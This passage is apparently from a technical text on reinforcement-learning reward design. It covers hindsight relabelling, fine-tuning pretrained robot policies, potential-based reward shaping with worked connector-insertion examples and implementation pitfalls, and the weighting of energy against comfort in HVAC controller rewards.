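Relabelling failed attempts works well when the agent can reach most goals in similar ways, as in pushing an object across a table. It is less suited to inserting a connector. Failed attempts end above the socket or against its rim, so relabelling them teaches the arm to reach places that the scripted approach already reaches, and gives it no example of the final alignment and snap. The method also needs a reward that can be calculated for any goal, which rules out a classifier trained on seated connectors but not a position threshold. If chance affects the outcome, relabelling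 can overrate actions, for example by crediting the arm with a position that the part reached only because it slipped.

### Pretrained robot policies

Another way to get frequent successes is to start with a broadly trained policy. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and an instruction and produces robot movements. In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) pretrained such a model on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many tasks and robots. They then fine-tuned it on demonstrations of one task and let it practise that task on real robots.

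A person judges whether each attempt succeeded, and this is the only feedback from the task. The system converts the judgement into a reward of −1 per step, 0 at the end of a successful attempt and a large penalty at the end of a failed one. This is a minimum-time reward with a penalty for failure, so it is not strictly success-only.

A value function learns to predict the number of steps left until success. The system uses it to judge each action by its advantage, which compares the outcome a little later with the original prediction:

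A = (rewards over the next N steps) + V(later state) − V(current state)

Suppose the value function predicts 400 more steps, and 50 steps later it predicts 320. The advantage is −50 − 320 + 400 = 30, because the robot is 30 steps ahead of the prediction. The system labels an action positive if its advantage exceeds a threshold for the task and negative otherwise, except that human corrections are always labeled positive. It then trains the policy on all the data with these labels. To run the robot, it conditions the policy on the positive label.

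Pretraining and fine-tuning change what the reward has to do. When the robot folded T-shirts and shorts, its success rate was already close to the maximum before practice began. At that rate, 20,000 steps contain many successes instead of ten, and the reward mainly has to distinguish fast attempts from slow ones and good habits from bad ones. Two rounds of 300 attempts, with no human corrections, raised the number of items folded per hour by 50%. In another test, the robot had to fold a shirt with the collar facing up, from a starting position where it often got this wrong. After two rounds of 600 attempts, it succeeded 97% of the time.

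The gains were larger on harder tasks. Practice more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate for making espresso and folding varied laundry. Assembling cardboard boxes for a real factory needed more data. Output fell after the first round, then doubled after the second.

Amin and colleagues acknowledge that their system explores very little. It relies on random variation in the policy and on human corrections, which is reasonable only if the starting policy already does roughly the right thing. An engineer can't assume this for an industrial connector. Stranghöner and colleagues say it is unclear whether the approach works for specialised assembly, which differs greatly from the pretraining tasks and has little data of its own. An engineer could find out early by counting successes in the first 20,000 steps, as with an untrained policy.

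Pretraining could also be combined with scripts. According to *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026), existing methods that use human help to fine-tune pretrained policies apply reinforcement learning to the whole task, without separating its stages. If a script handled the rest of the connector task, a pretrained policy might need to learn only the fine alignment.

### What the human help costs

Human help doesn't appear in the reward, but it is a large part of what training requires. Takeover time alone understates this help, because the operator also has to watch the robot between corrections. In the table, the whole training period therefore counts as attended wherever takeovers were possible. The hours for the pretrained policy are upper bounds, because they assume every practice attempt ran to its time limit.

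| System and task | Preparation | Robot time in training | Hands-on corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL, most tasks | 5 min of detector data, 20 to 30 demonstrations | 1 to 2.5 hours, attended | Frequent at first, then close to none |
| SHaRe-RL, connector | 40 detector demonstrations, 20 task demonstrations, writing the scripts | 3 hours, attended | Frequent at first, then none |
| Chunks with takeovers, simulated window | 50 demonstrations of up to a minute | 3 hours, attended | 12 to 15 min |
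| Pretrained policy, T-shirts and shorts | Pretraining, task demonstrations | Up to 33 hours | None |
| Pretrained policy, boxes | Pretraining, task demonstrations | Up to 320 hours | In 720 of 1,920 attempts |

The pretrained policy also needed people to judge every attempt and reset the scene. Even with a high starting success rate, practice takes a long time when each attempt lasts minutes. The tasks are much longer than inserting a connector, with limits of 200 seconds for the clothes and 600 for the boxes, so the hours of practice aren't evidence that pretraining is less efficient.

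The three hours of operator time for the connector are modest if the factory makes thousands of the same product, but they matter more if it changes products every week. Stranghöner and colleagues' trained policy also inserted two other connector types without further training, though more slowly. In simulation, Jin and colleagues' policies seated windows of three new sizes in 87% to 100% of attempts. If a policy transfers this well, the factory can train it once for a whole family of parts, but it still has to check that the success detector works on each new one.

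## Adding intermediate rewards without changing the goal

Reward shaping takes only a few lines of code, while demonstrations, takeovers and scripted phases all take a person's time. The designer adds intermediate rewards, for example each time the arm brings the connector closer to the socket. Failed attempts then earn different returns, so the learning algorithm can tell better actions from worse ones before the first success. But collecting the extra rewards may bring a higher return than doing the task.

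### The bicycle that went in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal and did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, according to their description as quoted in Klassen's (2016) lecture *Policy invariance under reward transformations*.

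Suppose the agent receives +1 whenever its distance to the goal falls by one, and nothing when the distance rises. It can then gain +1 by moving from distance 5 to 4 and back, and repeat this for as long as the episode lasts. The fix is to make the penalty for moving away equal to the reward for moving closer. If each position's score is its negative distance to the goal, and the reward is the change in score, moving from 5 to 4 gives +1, moving back gives −1, and the round trip gives 0.

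The connector arm can exploit the same fault. Suppose it gets 1 for success and a bonus of 0.05 for every step that brings the part closer to its seat, with no discounting. If it inserts the part in 35 steps, all toward the seat, its return is 2.75. If it first moves the part back and forth 27 times and then inserts it at step 89, its return is 4.10. A smaller bonus would shrink the difference but not remove it.

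### Differences of a potential

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this remedy into a general rule. The designer chooses a potential Φ, which is a score for every state, and adds the following to the ordinary reward for moving from state s to state s′:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The theorem shows that the shaped and original rewards have the same best policies for any potential, even a bad one.

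The reason is that the shaping rewards cancel over an episode. For an attempt that passes through states s₀, s₁, … s_N, the shaped return is

G′ = G + [γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γᴺ⁻¹[γΦ(s_N) − Φ(s_N₋₁)]

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the same happens for every state between the first and the last. This leaves

G′ = G + γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

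If the potential is zero wherever an attempt ends, then G′ = G − Φ(s₀). The policy doesn't affect the starting state, so shaping shifts every policy's expected return by the same amount. For example, the connector reward of −1 per step and −100 at the force limit gave the four outcomes returns of −35, −45, −90 and −105. With a starting potential of −35, these become 0, −10, −55 and −70. The order, the gaps and the indifference points between gambles stay the same, so a designer who has checked the original reward by hand does not need to repeat the check after shaping.

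The name comes from physics, where the energy needed to climb a hill depends on the starting and ending heights, not on the path taken. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) formalizes this analogy.

The theorem also has a version for single actions. Klassen shows that shaping lowers the value of every action in a state by the same Φ(s), whichever policy the agent follows afterwards. Shaping therefore doesn't change the action gap, which Sowerby and colleagues used to explain slow learning, but it does change how soon the agent can detect it. With the discounted success reward, the loss of about 0.007 from a wasted step shows up only in the return of the whole attempt. If the potential of each state equals the best return achievable from it, the wasted step itself earns −0.007, while a correct step earns 0 on average. An agent with such a potential would only need to look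 one step ahead. Nobody has this potential before training, because finding it amounts to solving the task, but a rough estimate can still give the agent some of the information earlier.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: for any shaping reward that is not equivalent to a difference of potentials, there is some environment and some original reward for which it changes the best policy. Other shaping rewards can still be harmless in particular environments. For example, a bonus for approaching the goal does no harm on a conveyor that can only move forwards, because the conveyor cannot go back and collect the bonus again. A designer who does not know how the environment behaves needs the potential form to guarantee that the best policy stays the same. For a designer who does know, *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterises all the changes to a reward that preserve the best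 policies in a given task.

### Endings, time limits and other conditions

The cancellation leaves the term γᴺΦ(s_N), which many implementations fail to remove. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two final states. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With γ = 0.99, entering the first earns 990 and entering the second earns 109.9, so the agent learns to prefer the final state with no reward. The potential has to be zero in both final states.

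The potential should also be set to zero when an attempt runs out of time. Suppose success earns 1, there is no discounting, and the connector's potential rises from 0 at the start to 0.9 just above the socket. If the code leaves the potential in place at the time limit, an arm that hovers just above the socket until then earns a total of 0.9. An arm that inserts the part in 80% of attempts and trips the force limit in the rest, where the code sets the potential to zero, averages 0.8. Training would therefore favor hovering. If the code sets the potential to zero at the time limit, the hovering arm loses its 0.9 in the last step and earns a total of 0. Grześ notes that the state where one attempt timed out can keep its usual potential in attempts that pass through it.

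Some learning code instead treats a time limit as a pause and adds the estimated value of the last state, as though the attempt had continued. The last state should then keep its usual potential, because its estimated value is already lower by that amount.

Three other mistakes break the cancellation:

- **A different discount factor.** If the learner uses γ = 0.99 and the shaping term uses 1, the agent receives an extra 1% of the potential at every step. An arm that hovers for 55 steps at a potential of 0.9 collects about 0.38 this way, compared with 1 for a success.
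- **Clipping.** Code that cuts negative rewards to zero brings back the bicycle's reward.
- **A potential that depends on hidden history.** If the score depends on whether the part has already snapped in, the state has to include that fact.

Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2012 that the potential can change during training without changing the goal, so a program can learn it while the agent practises. An engineer can test for most of these mistakes by fixing the potential and adding up the discounted shaping rewards over a recorded attempt, which should total −Φ(s₀) however the attempt went.

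### Shaping as a guess about value

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares two agents that learn action values. One starts with estimates Q₀(s, a) and receives shaping rewards based on the potential Φ. The other starts with Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s) and receives no shaping rewards. Wiewiora proved that, given the same experience, both agents change their estimates by the same amounts.

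A single update shows why. Suppose Φ(s) = 0.4, Φ(s′) = 0.5, γ = 0.99, the original reward is 0 and Q₀ is 0 everywhere. The shaped agent receives a reward of 0.99 × 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.095, which is also its error because its estimates are zero. The other agent starts with estimates of 0.4 in s and 0.5 in s′, so its error is also 0.99 × 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.095. The two agents also choose actions with the same probabilities under the usual rules, because those rules compare actions within a state, and Φ(s) is the same for every action in that state.

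Potential-based shaping therefore gives the learner prior knowledge about how good each state is. Experience gradually overrides this knowledge, as it does any initial estimate. In a small task with a table of values, the designer could use the potential to set the table's initial values instead. A neural network has no such table, so shaping is a convenient way to supply the same knowledge. Shaping and setting initial values are no longer exactly equivalent if the potential changes during training.

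Wiewiora points out that the equivalence also means a badly chosen potential can slow learning enormously, as badly chosen initial estimates did in Koenig and Simmons's analysis. Even a perfect potential can fail if it does not fit the agent's initial estimates. In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko (2025) gave an agent in a 25 × 25 grid the true value of every state as its potential. The agent learned quickly when its initial estimates were 0, but when they were 1 or −1 it had not learned the task after 100,000 steps.

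Their explanation starts from the first update. An action looks better than before only if

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) > (1 − γ) × Q₀

Here r is the original reward and Q₀ is the initial estimate. If Q₀ is too high, even good actions return less than expected, so the agent has to try everything. If Q₀ is too low, the agent settles on the first action it tries. A reward of −1 per step causes a similar problem because it can outweigh a small rise in potential, so the agent gets a negative total reward for a step that makes progress.

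Adding a constant to the potential of every state except the endings can correct this. With γ = 0.99, subtracting 100 raises the reward for every ordinary step by 1, which cancels the step penalty. Of the constants Müller and Kudenko (2025) tried, this one gave the best policies on the task of driving an underpowered car out of a valley. However, it also gives the agent a large positive reward for ending an episode anywhere. With the corresponding correction in their grid task, the agent learned almost at once in some runs, but in others it kept returning to the place where an earlier episode had run out of time.

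### A potential for the connector

For the connector, a potential should be positive and smaller than the reward for success. Ending an attempt with the part seated then earns a positive reward in the last step, and ending it anywhere else earns a negative one. Two candidates, for a success reward of 1, are

Φ₁ = 0.8 − 0.02z

Φ₂ = 0.8 − 0.02(z + x + θ)

Here z is the height above the seated position and x the sideways error, both in millimetres, and θ is the angular error in degrees. Both potentials drop to zero when the attempt ends.

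Suppose the connector rests on the rim of the socket with z = 8, x = 3 and θ = 4. The table shows the shaping reward for four movements, with γ = 0.99. The last column uses Φ₂ with the socket position miscalibrated by 20 mm, on the same side as the part.

| Movement | Height only (Φ₁) | Height and alignment (Φ₂) | Φ₂ with the wrong target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 mm towards the socket | −0.006 | +0.015 | −0.022 |
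| 1 mm away from the socket | −0.006 | −0.025 | +0.018 |
| 1° towards the right angle | −0.006 | +0.015 | +0.018 |
| None | −0.006 | −0.005 | −0.002 |

The height potential gives the same reward for all four, so it doesn't help when the arm most needs guidance. The vertical-distance reward in Stranghöner and colleagues' comparison failed because of the same flat region, and taking differences does not remove it. Adding alignment rewards the arm for sliding and turning in the right direction.

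The miscalibrated potential sends the arm away from the socket, but it does not change the ranking of policies. If every attempt starts with z = 20, x = 5 and θ = 5, the three potentials lower all returns by 0.4, 0.2 and 0 respectively, and the return for a success is still exactly 1 higher than for a failure. However, the miscalibrated potential harms exploration. An arm that used to succeed by chance in 5% of attempts may almost never succeed while it follows this potential, and without successes it has little evidence to correct for the error.

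Even Φ₂ can penalize small improvements near the socket. When a potential is positive and γ is below 1, discounting can remove more than a small improvement adds, which makes the reward negative. At a potential of 0.7, the arm has to move about 0.35 mm closer to the goal in a step, or 3.5 mm per second, to avoid a negative reward. That is about the clearance between the parts, so the final corrections may well be smaller. They still earn more than standing still, but an agent with initial estimates of 0 will rate them below actions it has never tried. Müller and Kudenko (2025) suggest a potential that grows exponentially towards the goal. Raising γ to 0.999 also helps, since it lowers the required movement to 0.035 mm.

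For tasks with several stages, a potential can count subgoals. In an example from Klassen's lecture, an agent must pick up four flags in order and then reach a goal. If the task takes about t steps and the agent has completed n of the five subgoals, the potential is −(5 − n − 0.5) × t/5, the negative of a rough estimate of the steps that remain. For the connector task with a tug test, the potential could depend on the stage of the reward machine in the same way.

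### How much shaping helps

*Unpacking Reward Shaping* (Gupta, Zhai and Pacchiano, 2022) proves that particular choices of shaping reward reduce the number of samples needed by agents that explore by seeking out novel states, without lowering their eventual performance. The result does not cover every shaping reward an engineer might write.

*Beyond Pixels* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a large gain in speed on a real Franka arm. The system tracks points on the gripper and the objects, scores progress with a short program fitted to five demonstrations, and uses the score as a potential. The paper compares it with a success-only reward from a classifier and with ReWiND-CT, another learned dense reward. The policies also started from demonstrations, five for the box and peg tasks and 20 for the bulb task.

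| Task | Training time | Success-only | ReWiND-CT | Learned potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a peg | 20 min | 0/20 | 5/20 | 20/20 |
| Insert a peg | 60 min | 8/20 | 20/20 | 20/20 |
| Open a box | 20 min | 0/20 | 8/20 | 20/20 |
| Open a box | 60 min | 0/20 | 20/20 | 20/20 |
| Unscrew a bulb | 60 min | 0/20 | 0/20 | 9/20 |

The learned reward has a second part, which makes it harder to credit the results to the potential alone. Xu and colleagues worried that an arm that lifts an object and drops it at the last step gets nearly the same return as one that never grasps it. They therefore record the highest potential reached so far as a milestone and add a second potential based on it, which never falls during an attempt. Their proof that this preserves the best policy covers discounted tasks that never end. When attempts end, Grześ's condition applies to the milestones too. Returning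 them to zero at the end makes the drop and the missed grasp score alike, as they do under the success-only reward. Keeping them changes the goal, because partial success then adds a lasting reward.

Other recent manipulation systems use the same form. *Robo-Dopamine* (2025) uses a learned progress score as the potential for high-precision tasks. *Grasp-Oriented Non-Prehensile Manipulation via Learning a Graspability Field* (2026) measures how far an object is from a graspable position. It uses a difference of potentials rather than a reward based directly on that distance, because the direct reward can slow learning.

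Potentials also tolerate poor information better than ordinary rewards do. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) asked small vision-language models which of two camera images was closer to the goal, and trained a potential on the answers. On the five simulated tasks in their main comparison, the answers were right only 55% to 75% of the time, compared with 49.5% for always naming the same image. The potential still sped up learning on all five tasks, compared with the sparse reward alone. When they added the same kind of answers directly to the sparse reward, the agent did poorly on three of the five. On a button-pressing task, the learned potential beat a hand-written dense reward with access to the objects' exact positions, because the dense reward led to worse final policies.

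They also tested misleading potentials by replacing the model with a labeller whose accuracy they controlled. When more than half the answers were wrong, the arm initially learned to open a door more slowly than with the sparse reward. Even when every answer was wrong, it still learned the task and eventually did better than with the sparse reward alone, perhaps because the misdirected rewards made it explore more. Learning became clearly faster at 60% accuracy. This experiment was simulated, however, and a real arm that follows a wrong potential early in training may damage parts.

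Shaping sped up learning much less for a humanoid robot. In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023) used PPO to train a simulated robot to run. They added three common shaping terms, for upright posture, body height and joint positions, either directly or as differences of potentials, and trained each version ten times. The potential-based version scored slightly higher on the original reward and reached that score slightly sooner. Its final scores also varied less between runs, with a variance of 0.95, compared with 1.91 for the direct version and 2.03 without shaping.

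The main benefit was easier tuning. Jeon and colleagues varied each shaping weight from a tenth of its tuned value to ten times that value. Changing the weights of the direct terms often made the robot run badly, while changing those of the potential terms made little difference. This may be partly because the potential terms are small. The robot acts 100 times a second, so its posture changes little from one step to the next, and the differences in potential are small even with a large weight. Jeon and colleagues also used γ = 1 in the shaping term and 0.99 in the learner because this made training faster and more stable, but it meant that the exact guarantee did not apply.

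### Weighted sums and switching rewards

Most robot rewards are weighted sums of many terms, added directly. The humanoid's original reward had eight, covering speed, turning, smoothness, torque, joint limits and falls, and shaping added three more. Each weight affects how the robot trades that term off against all the others. For instance, a large direct reward for an upright torso made the robot run badly, because a running body naturally leans and sways. With a direct reward for a height of 0.60 m, the robot ran at 0.596 m. When the same term was used as a potential, it ran at 0.639 m, so the suggested height had much less influence on the final gait.

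Before converting such a sum, the designer has to separate the terms that state the goal from those that only guide the agent. Only the guiding terms belong in the potential, because the potential form would cancel a penalty that is part of the goal. If an engineer turned a contact-force penalty into a potential, the arm would lose reward as it pressed on the housing and get it back on letting go, so pressing hard would barely reduce its total reward.

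If the arm received Φ₂ itself at every step, instead of the change in Φ₂, it would earn more by hovering than by inserting the connector. Hovering at a score of 0.7 from step 35 to step 90 would earn 38.5, while inserting the connector would earn 1 and end the attempt.

Another approach uses the direct reward early in training and then removes it. Luo, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Balance Between Efficient and Effective Learning*, trained a simulated arm on a distance reward for a set number of episodes and then switched to a sparse one. The distance reward was inaccurate because a neural network estimated the target's position from a single camera, with an average error of about 1.4 cm. On a reaching task, switching gave a final score about 10 points higher than the distance reward alone, and both beat the purely sparse reward, which scored at most 120. Success rates differed much less,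 at 95% for the sparse reward and 100% for the others. Each result comes from only three runs, and the score was the distance reward computed from true positions, which puts the arm trained only on the sparse reward at a disadvantage.

Switching lets the final stage train on the correct reward, but the agent enters that stage with behavior and value estimates learned from the old one. If it learned to hover, it may have no successes after the switch, and the sparse reward then gives it nothing to learn from. A sensible time to switch is when the current policy passes the goal-hit count that Vasan and colleagues used. Algorithms that reuse stored data also need to recalculate the old rewards. With a potential, nobody has to choose when to switch, and measurement errors cancel with the rest of the potential, provided that the code uses the same reading when it adds a state's potential and when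 it subtracts it.

### Whether to accept biased guidance

The reason to use any kind of shaping is that training time is limited. A correct reward is of little use if robot time runs out before the first success. After an hour of training on the real robot, the arm rewarded only for success had not opened a single box in testing, even with demonstrations.

The objection to direct bonuses is that they keep influencing the policy after the agent no longer needs them, as with the humanoid's height and the button-pressing arm. Vasan and colleagues' guided arms ended up slower than arms trained on a minimum-time reward.

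One argument for direct bonuses is that the theorem concerns the best policy, which training rarely reaches. For instance, the thirst penalty in Singh and colleagues' grid was useful even though it wasn't a difference of potentials. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* treats invariance, which the potential form guarantees, as separate from how informative a reward is. A potential can leave the best policy unchanged and still teach the agent nothing, as Φ₁ does on the rim.

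The reply is persuasive for a short training run but weaker for a factory, which will use the policy for thousands of insertions after training ends and may keep training it. Almost any direct bonus based on the state can be made potential-based with one subtraction, so the engineer can try that version first with little extra work. If the arm still doesn't learn, a direct bonus is a reasonable way to get the first successes, as long as the last stage of training uses the original reward and the engineer judges the result by insertions and damaged parts.

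## Combining energy and comfort in a reward for an HVAC controller

To weigh a cold room against a kilowatt-hour, the office study used the default reward from Sinergym, an open-source tool that connects learning algorithms to the building simulator EnergyPlus:

r = −ω × λ_P × P − (1 − ω) × λ_T × D

P is the power the HVAC system draws, in watts. D is how far the indoor temperature is outside the comfort band, in degrees Celsius, and is zero inside the band. The energy weight ω is between 0 and 1, and the comfort weight is 1 − ω. Watts and degrees have no common unit, so the scales λ_P (per watt) and λ_T (per degree) convert P and D to plain numbers.

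With ω = 0.5, λ_P = 0.0001 and λ_T = 1, a system that draws 6 kW while the room is half a degree too cold gets −0.3 for energy and −0.25 for discomfort, a total of −0.55. The best possible reward is zero, which the system gets when the room is comfortable and it draws no power.

### The price of a degree

The reward fixes how much power the controller should spend to remove one degree of discomfort. The two penalties are equal when

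P = (1 − ω) × λ_T / (ω × λ_P)

An older version of Sinergym's *Rewards*, a page of the tool's documentation, lists the defaults as 0.0001 per watt, 1 per degree and an energy weight of 0.5. Sinergym has kept the same power scale since. With these scales, the exchange rate depends on the energy weight as follows:

| Energy weight ω | Power worth one degree of discomfort |
|---|---|
| 0.75 | 3.3 kW |
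| 0.5 | 10 kW |
| 0.25 | 30 kW |
| 0.1 | 90 kW |

Under the default, one degree of discomfort for an hour counts as much as 10 kWh. An owner can judge this figure more easily than a weight. If electricity costs 20 cents per kWh and 20 people work in the office, a degree of discomfort is by default worth $2 an hour, or 10 cents per person. If the owner thinks that each degree makes a person lose 30 cents' worth of work per hour, the value should be $6, or 30 kWh, which requires an energy weight of 0.25.

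Changing a scale affects the trade-off between energy and comfort in the same way as changing a weight. With equal weights, halving λ_P to 0.00005 makes one degree of discomfort count as much as 20 kW of power, double the previous amount. Keeping λ_P at 0.0001 and lowering ω to one third has the same effect. The second reward is exactly 4/3 times the first, so both have the same best policies, but the overall size of the reward can affect training. For example, SAC adds a bonus for varied actions, which counts for less when the rewards are larger.

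Equal weights therefore don't mean that energy and comfort matter equally. The current version of Sinergym's *Rewards* warns that designers must adjust the scales for each building. The tool also models an office with nearly 11 times the floor area. If that office also draws 11 times the power and holds 11 times as many people, the default scales still equate a degree of discomfort for all of them with 10 kW, so each person's comfort counts for an eleventh as much as in the small office.

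Sinergym also offers a reward that automatically scales its energy and comfort terms using a moving average of the largest penalties. This saves the designer some work, but according to the documentation, the reward is less accurate early in a simulation. The weight of a one-degree comfort violation relative to energy use can also change during training without anyone deciding to change it.

Where electricity prices vary, the energy term can use cost instead of power. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues multiply power by the current tariff and the length of the step, and add up the discomfort in every zone. If avoiding a degree-hour of discomfort is worth $2, the controller should use up to 20 kWh to avoid it at 10 cents per kWh, but only up to 5 kWh at 40 cents. Another Sinergym reward has separate terms for power and energy cost, which counts the same kilowatt-hour twice unless the power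 term represents something else, such as emissions.

The formula itself can contain a mistake. In *Sinergym*, Campoy-Nieves, Manjavacas and colleagues (2024) print the discomfort term as |T − T_up| + |T − T_low|, where T is the indoor temperature and T_up and T_low are the limits of the comfort band, but explain in words that the penalty is zero inside the band. Code that followed the printed formula would give a penalty equal to the band's width inside the band and add two for each degree outside it. Adding the width at every step doesn't change the best policy when every episode lasts a year, but the doubling makes each degree outside the band count as much as 20 kW of power instead of 10 kW.

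In their data-centre experiments, Campoy-Nieves and colleagues used a power scale of 0.00005 and equal weights, so the reward penalised a 1 °C deviation from the temperature band as much as 20 kW of power. Their best PPO controller drew 17,221 W on average, and its average deviation was 0.0009 °C. The runner-up drew 68 W less, but its average deviation was 0.0059 °C. The extra 0.005 °C added the same penalty as 100 W, so the runner-up scored lower.

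### What counts as discomfort

The runner-up was outside the band 5.4% of the time, almost six times as much as the winner, at 0.9%. But when either controller was outside the band, it was off by only about 0.1 °C. Campoy-Nieves and colleagues consider the share of time outside the band an unreliable measure of comfort, because a long, slight deviation is often better than a short, large one.

The shape of the comfort term determines the outcome of such comparisons. The table gives the total penalty, before weighting, for two cold mornings. It uses e^D − 1 as the exponential penalty.

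| Shape | 1 °C too cold for 4 hours | 4 °C too cold for 1 hour |
|---|---|---|
| In or out (1 per hour outside the band) | 4 | 1 |
| Linear | 4 | 4 |
| Squared | 4 | 16 |
| Exponential | 6.9 | 53.6 |

A penalty that depends only on whether the temperature is inside the comfort band favours a short deviation over a longer one, however severe the short one is. It also gives no credit for bringing a cold room closer to the band. Brusey, Hintea and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning-based Thermal Comfort Control for Vehicle Cabins*, used this kind of penalty for a simulated car. The comfort penalty was 0 when the temperature felt by the occupant was within 1 °C of 24 °C and 1 otherwise. They added an energy penalty equal to the power in watts divided by 30,000, so one uncomfortable step was penalised as much as drawing 30 kW.

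Training for 200,000 episodes of 500 steps still produced a controller that kept the occupant comfortable 67% of the time using an average of 0.77 kW, compared with 55% and 0.88 kW for the best hand-written controller. A car cabin warms up quickly, so random actions reach the comfortable range fairly often. However, Brusey and colleagues note that from a very hot or cold start, an episode could end before any policy reached comfort, and then "any policy looks equally bad." The energy term makes this worse, because a controller that leaves the heating off gets the highest return in such an episode. A designer who wants the in-or-out preference could keep it and use the distance to the comfortable range as a potential for reward shaping.

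A linear penalty rewards each degree of movement towards the band equally, however far away the temperature is. It therefore scores the two cold mornings as equally bad, though few occupants would agree. Squared and exponential penalties weight large deviations more heavily, but they also make the exchange rate between energy and comfort depend on the temperature. With the default scales and equal weights, the first degree of deviation is worth 17 kW under the exponential penalty, and the fourth is worth 345 kW. A few very cold hours can then dominate a year's return.

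All four shapes are flat inside the band, so the comfortable temperature that uses the least energy is usually right at the band's edge. One controller described by Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues has no band. Its reward penalizes the squared distance from 22 °C, which gives the agent a reason to correct even small errors but also rewards precision that occupants may not notice.

Comfort matters less when nobody is in the building. One of Sinergym's rewards includes discomfort only from 9 am to 7 pm and only energy use at other times. This allows the building to cool overnight, but the agent has to learn to start heating before 9 am, when heating only lowers its reward. Anyone who arrives at 8 am may also find a cold office. Using a count of the people present instead of fixed hours would account for early arrivals, but a controller that responds only to the current count would start heating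 too late.

Comfort also depends on more than air temperature. Fanger's predicted mean vote, a standard index, estimates how warm people feel from air temperature, the temperature of surrounding surfaces, humidity, air speed, clothing and activity. A reward based on it would penalize a cold wall beside a desk even if the air was at 21 °C. The reward can also vary within the temperature band, which gives the agent more to learn from. But it needs more sensors and some guesses. Brusey and colleagues, who used a simpler index, assumed that every occupant wore long trousers and a short-sleeved shirt. A reward can avoid such guesses by using occupants' votes or overrides, which the next section covers.

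An adaptive band is a simpler improvement. It is centred on a temperature that follows recent outdoor conditions:

T_n = 0.31 × T_rm + 17.8

T_rm is a running average of the outdoor temperature. The centre of the band is 20.9 °C when that average is 10 °C and 25.6 °C when it is 25 °C, so the band moves gradually through the year.

Wang, Mahdavi and colleagues (2025), in *An environment-adaptive SAC-based HVAC control of single-zone residential and office buildings*, made the weights depend on the outdoor temperature instead, so the amount of energy worth using to keep a room one degree closer to the comfort range changes with the weather. This may help an agent learn, but the designer should check that the owner would pay more for comfort on some days than on others.

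### Requirements outside the reward

When the reward is a weighted sum, the controller can trade any term against the others. If the reward penalizes stale air, the controller will leave the air stale whenever the penalty for the energy needed to bring in fresh air is larger. Raising the penalty for stale air makes this rarer but doesn't rule it out.

The alternative is to leave the requirement out of the reward and enforce it separately. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues describe an air-handling controller, trained with PPO, that does this for carbon dioxide. A fixed rule replaces any action the agent proposes that would push the concentration above 1,000 parts per million. The reward covers only temperature. The designer has one fewer weight to choose, and the limit holds whatever the agent has learned, as long as the sensor works and the fans have enough capacity.

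A disadvantage is that the agent learns little from the correction. Suppose it chooses almost no fresh air and the rule opens the damper. The reward results from the rule's action, but the agent learns as if its own action had produced it. It may keep making the same bad choice because the rule always corrects it. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues cite an energy-storage system with this problem, whose designers added penalties to the reward to give the agent some feedback. The same combination would suit ventilation, with the fixed rule enforcing the limit and a small penalty training the agent to stay clear of it.

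The range of allowed actions is another hard constraint. The office controller can't set the heating below 15 °C, so its reward doesn't need a penalty for frozen pipes. A badly chosen range can also make the goal impossible to achieve, as happened in the office in summer.

An engineer can also try to prove that a trained policy respects a limit. Ziadi, Rochd and colleagues (2026) did this in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* for a simulated group of eight small houses with a comfort band of 20 to 26 °C. They recorded the temperatures under the policy and estimated that the next temperature could differ from the nearest recorded case by at most 0.997 °C. If every recorded temperature is at least that far inside the band, rooms will stay within the band in similar situations.

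The bound is well below 3 °C, half the width of the band, so they reported a safety margin of 2.003 °C. The argument also requires the recorded temperatures to stay between about 21 and 25 °C, but they show only that temperatures stayed between 20 and 26 °C. They estimated the building's sensitivity from simulation data, so the result covers only conditions like those in the data.

Retraining with an energy weight of 0.01 in the reward made the policy smooth enough to certify. A larger energy weight made the policy operate closer to the limits and react more sharply, which enlarged the bound.

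### Why a reward at every step can still teach slowly

Although the HVAC reward arrives at every step, the number that follows an action says little about whether the action was good.

Thermal lag is one reason. In the simplest building model, the indoor temperature T follows

C × dT/dt = (T_out − T) / R + Q

C is the heat the building stores per degree, R is its resistance to heat loss, T_out is the outdoor temperature and Q is the heat from the HVAC system, the people and the sun. The product R × C is the time the building takes to complete 63% of its response to a change.

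Suppose the building's thermal time constant is 20 hours, and an extra 5 kW of electric heating would eventually warm it by 10 °C. Running that heating for one 15-minute step warms the building by only 0.12 °C. With the default reward, the energy penalty is 0.25 and the immediate gain in comfort is 0.06, so heating a cold room lowers the reward for that step. But the warmth fades slowly, and if the room would otherwise stay well below the comfort band, the extra heat improves the comfort term by 5 in total, 20 times the energy penalty. Discounting reduces this benefit to about 2.8 with γ = 0.99 and about 0.6 with γ = 0.9.

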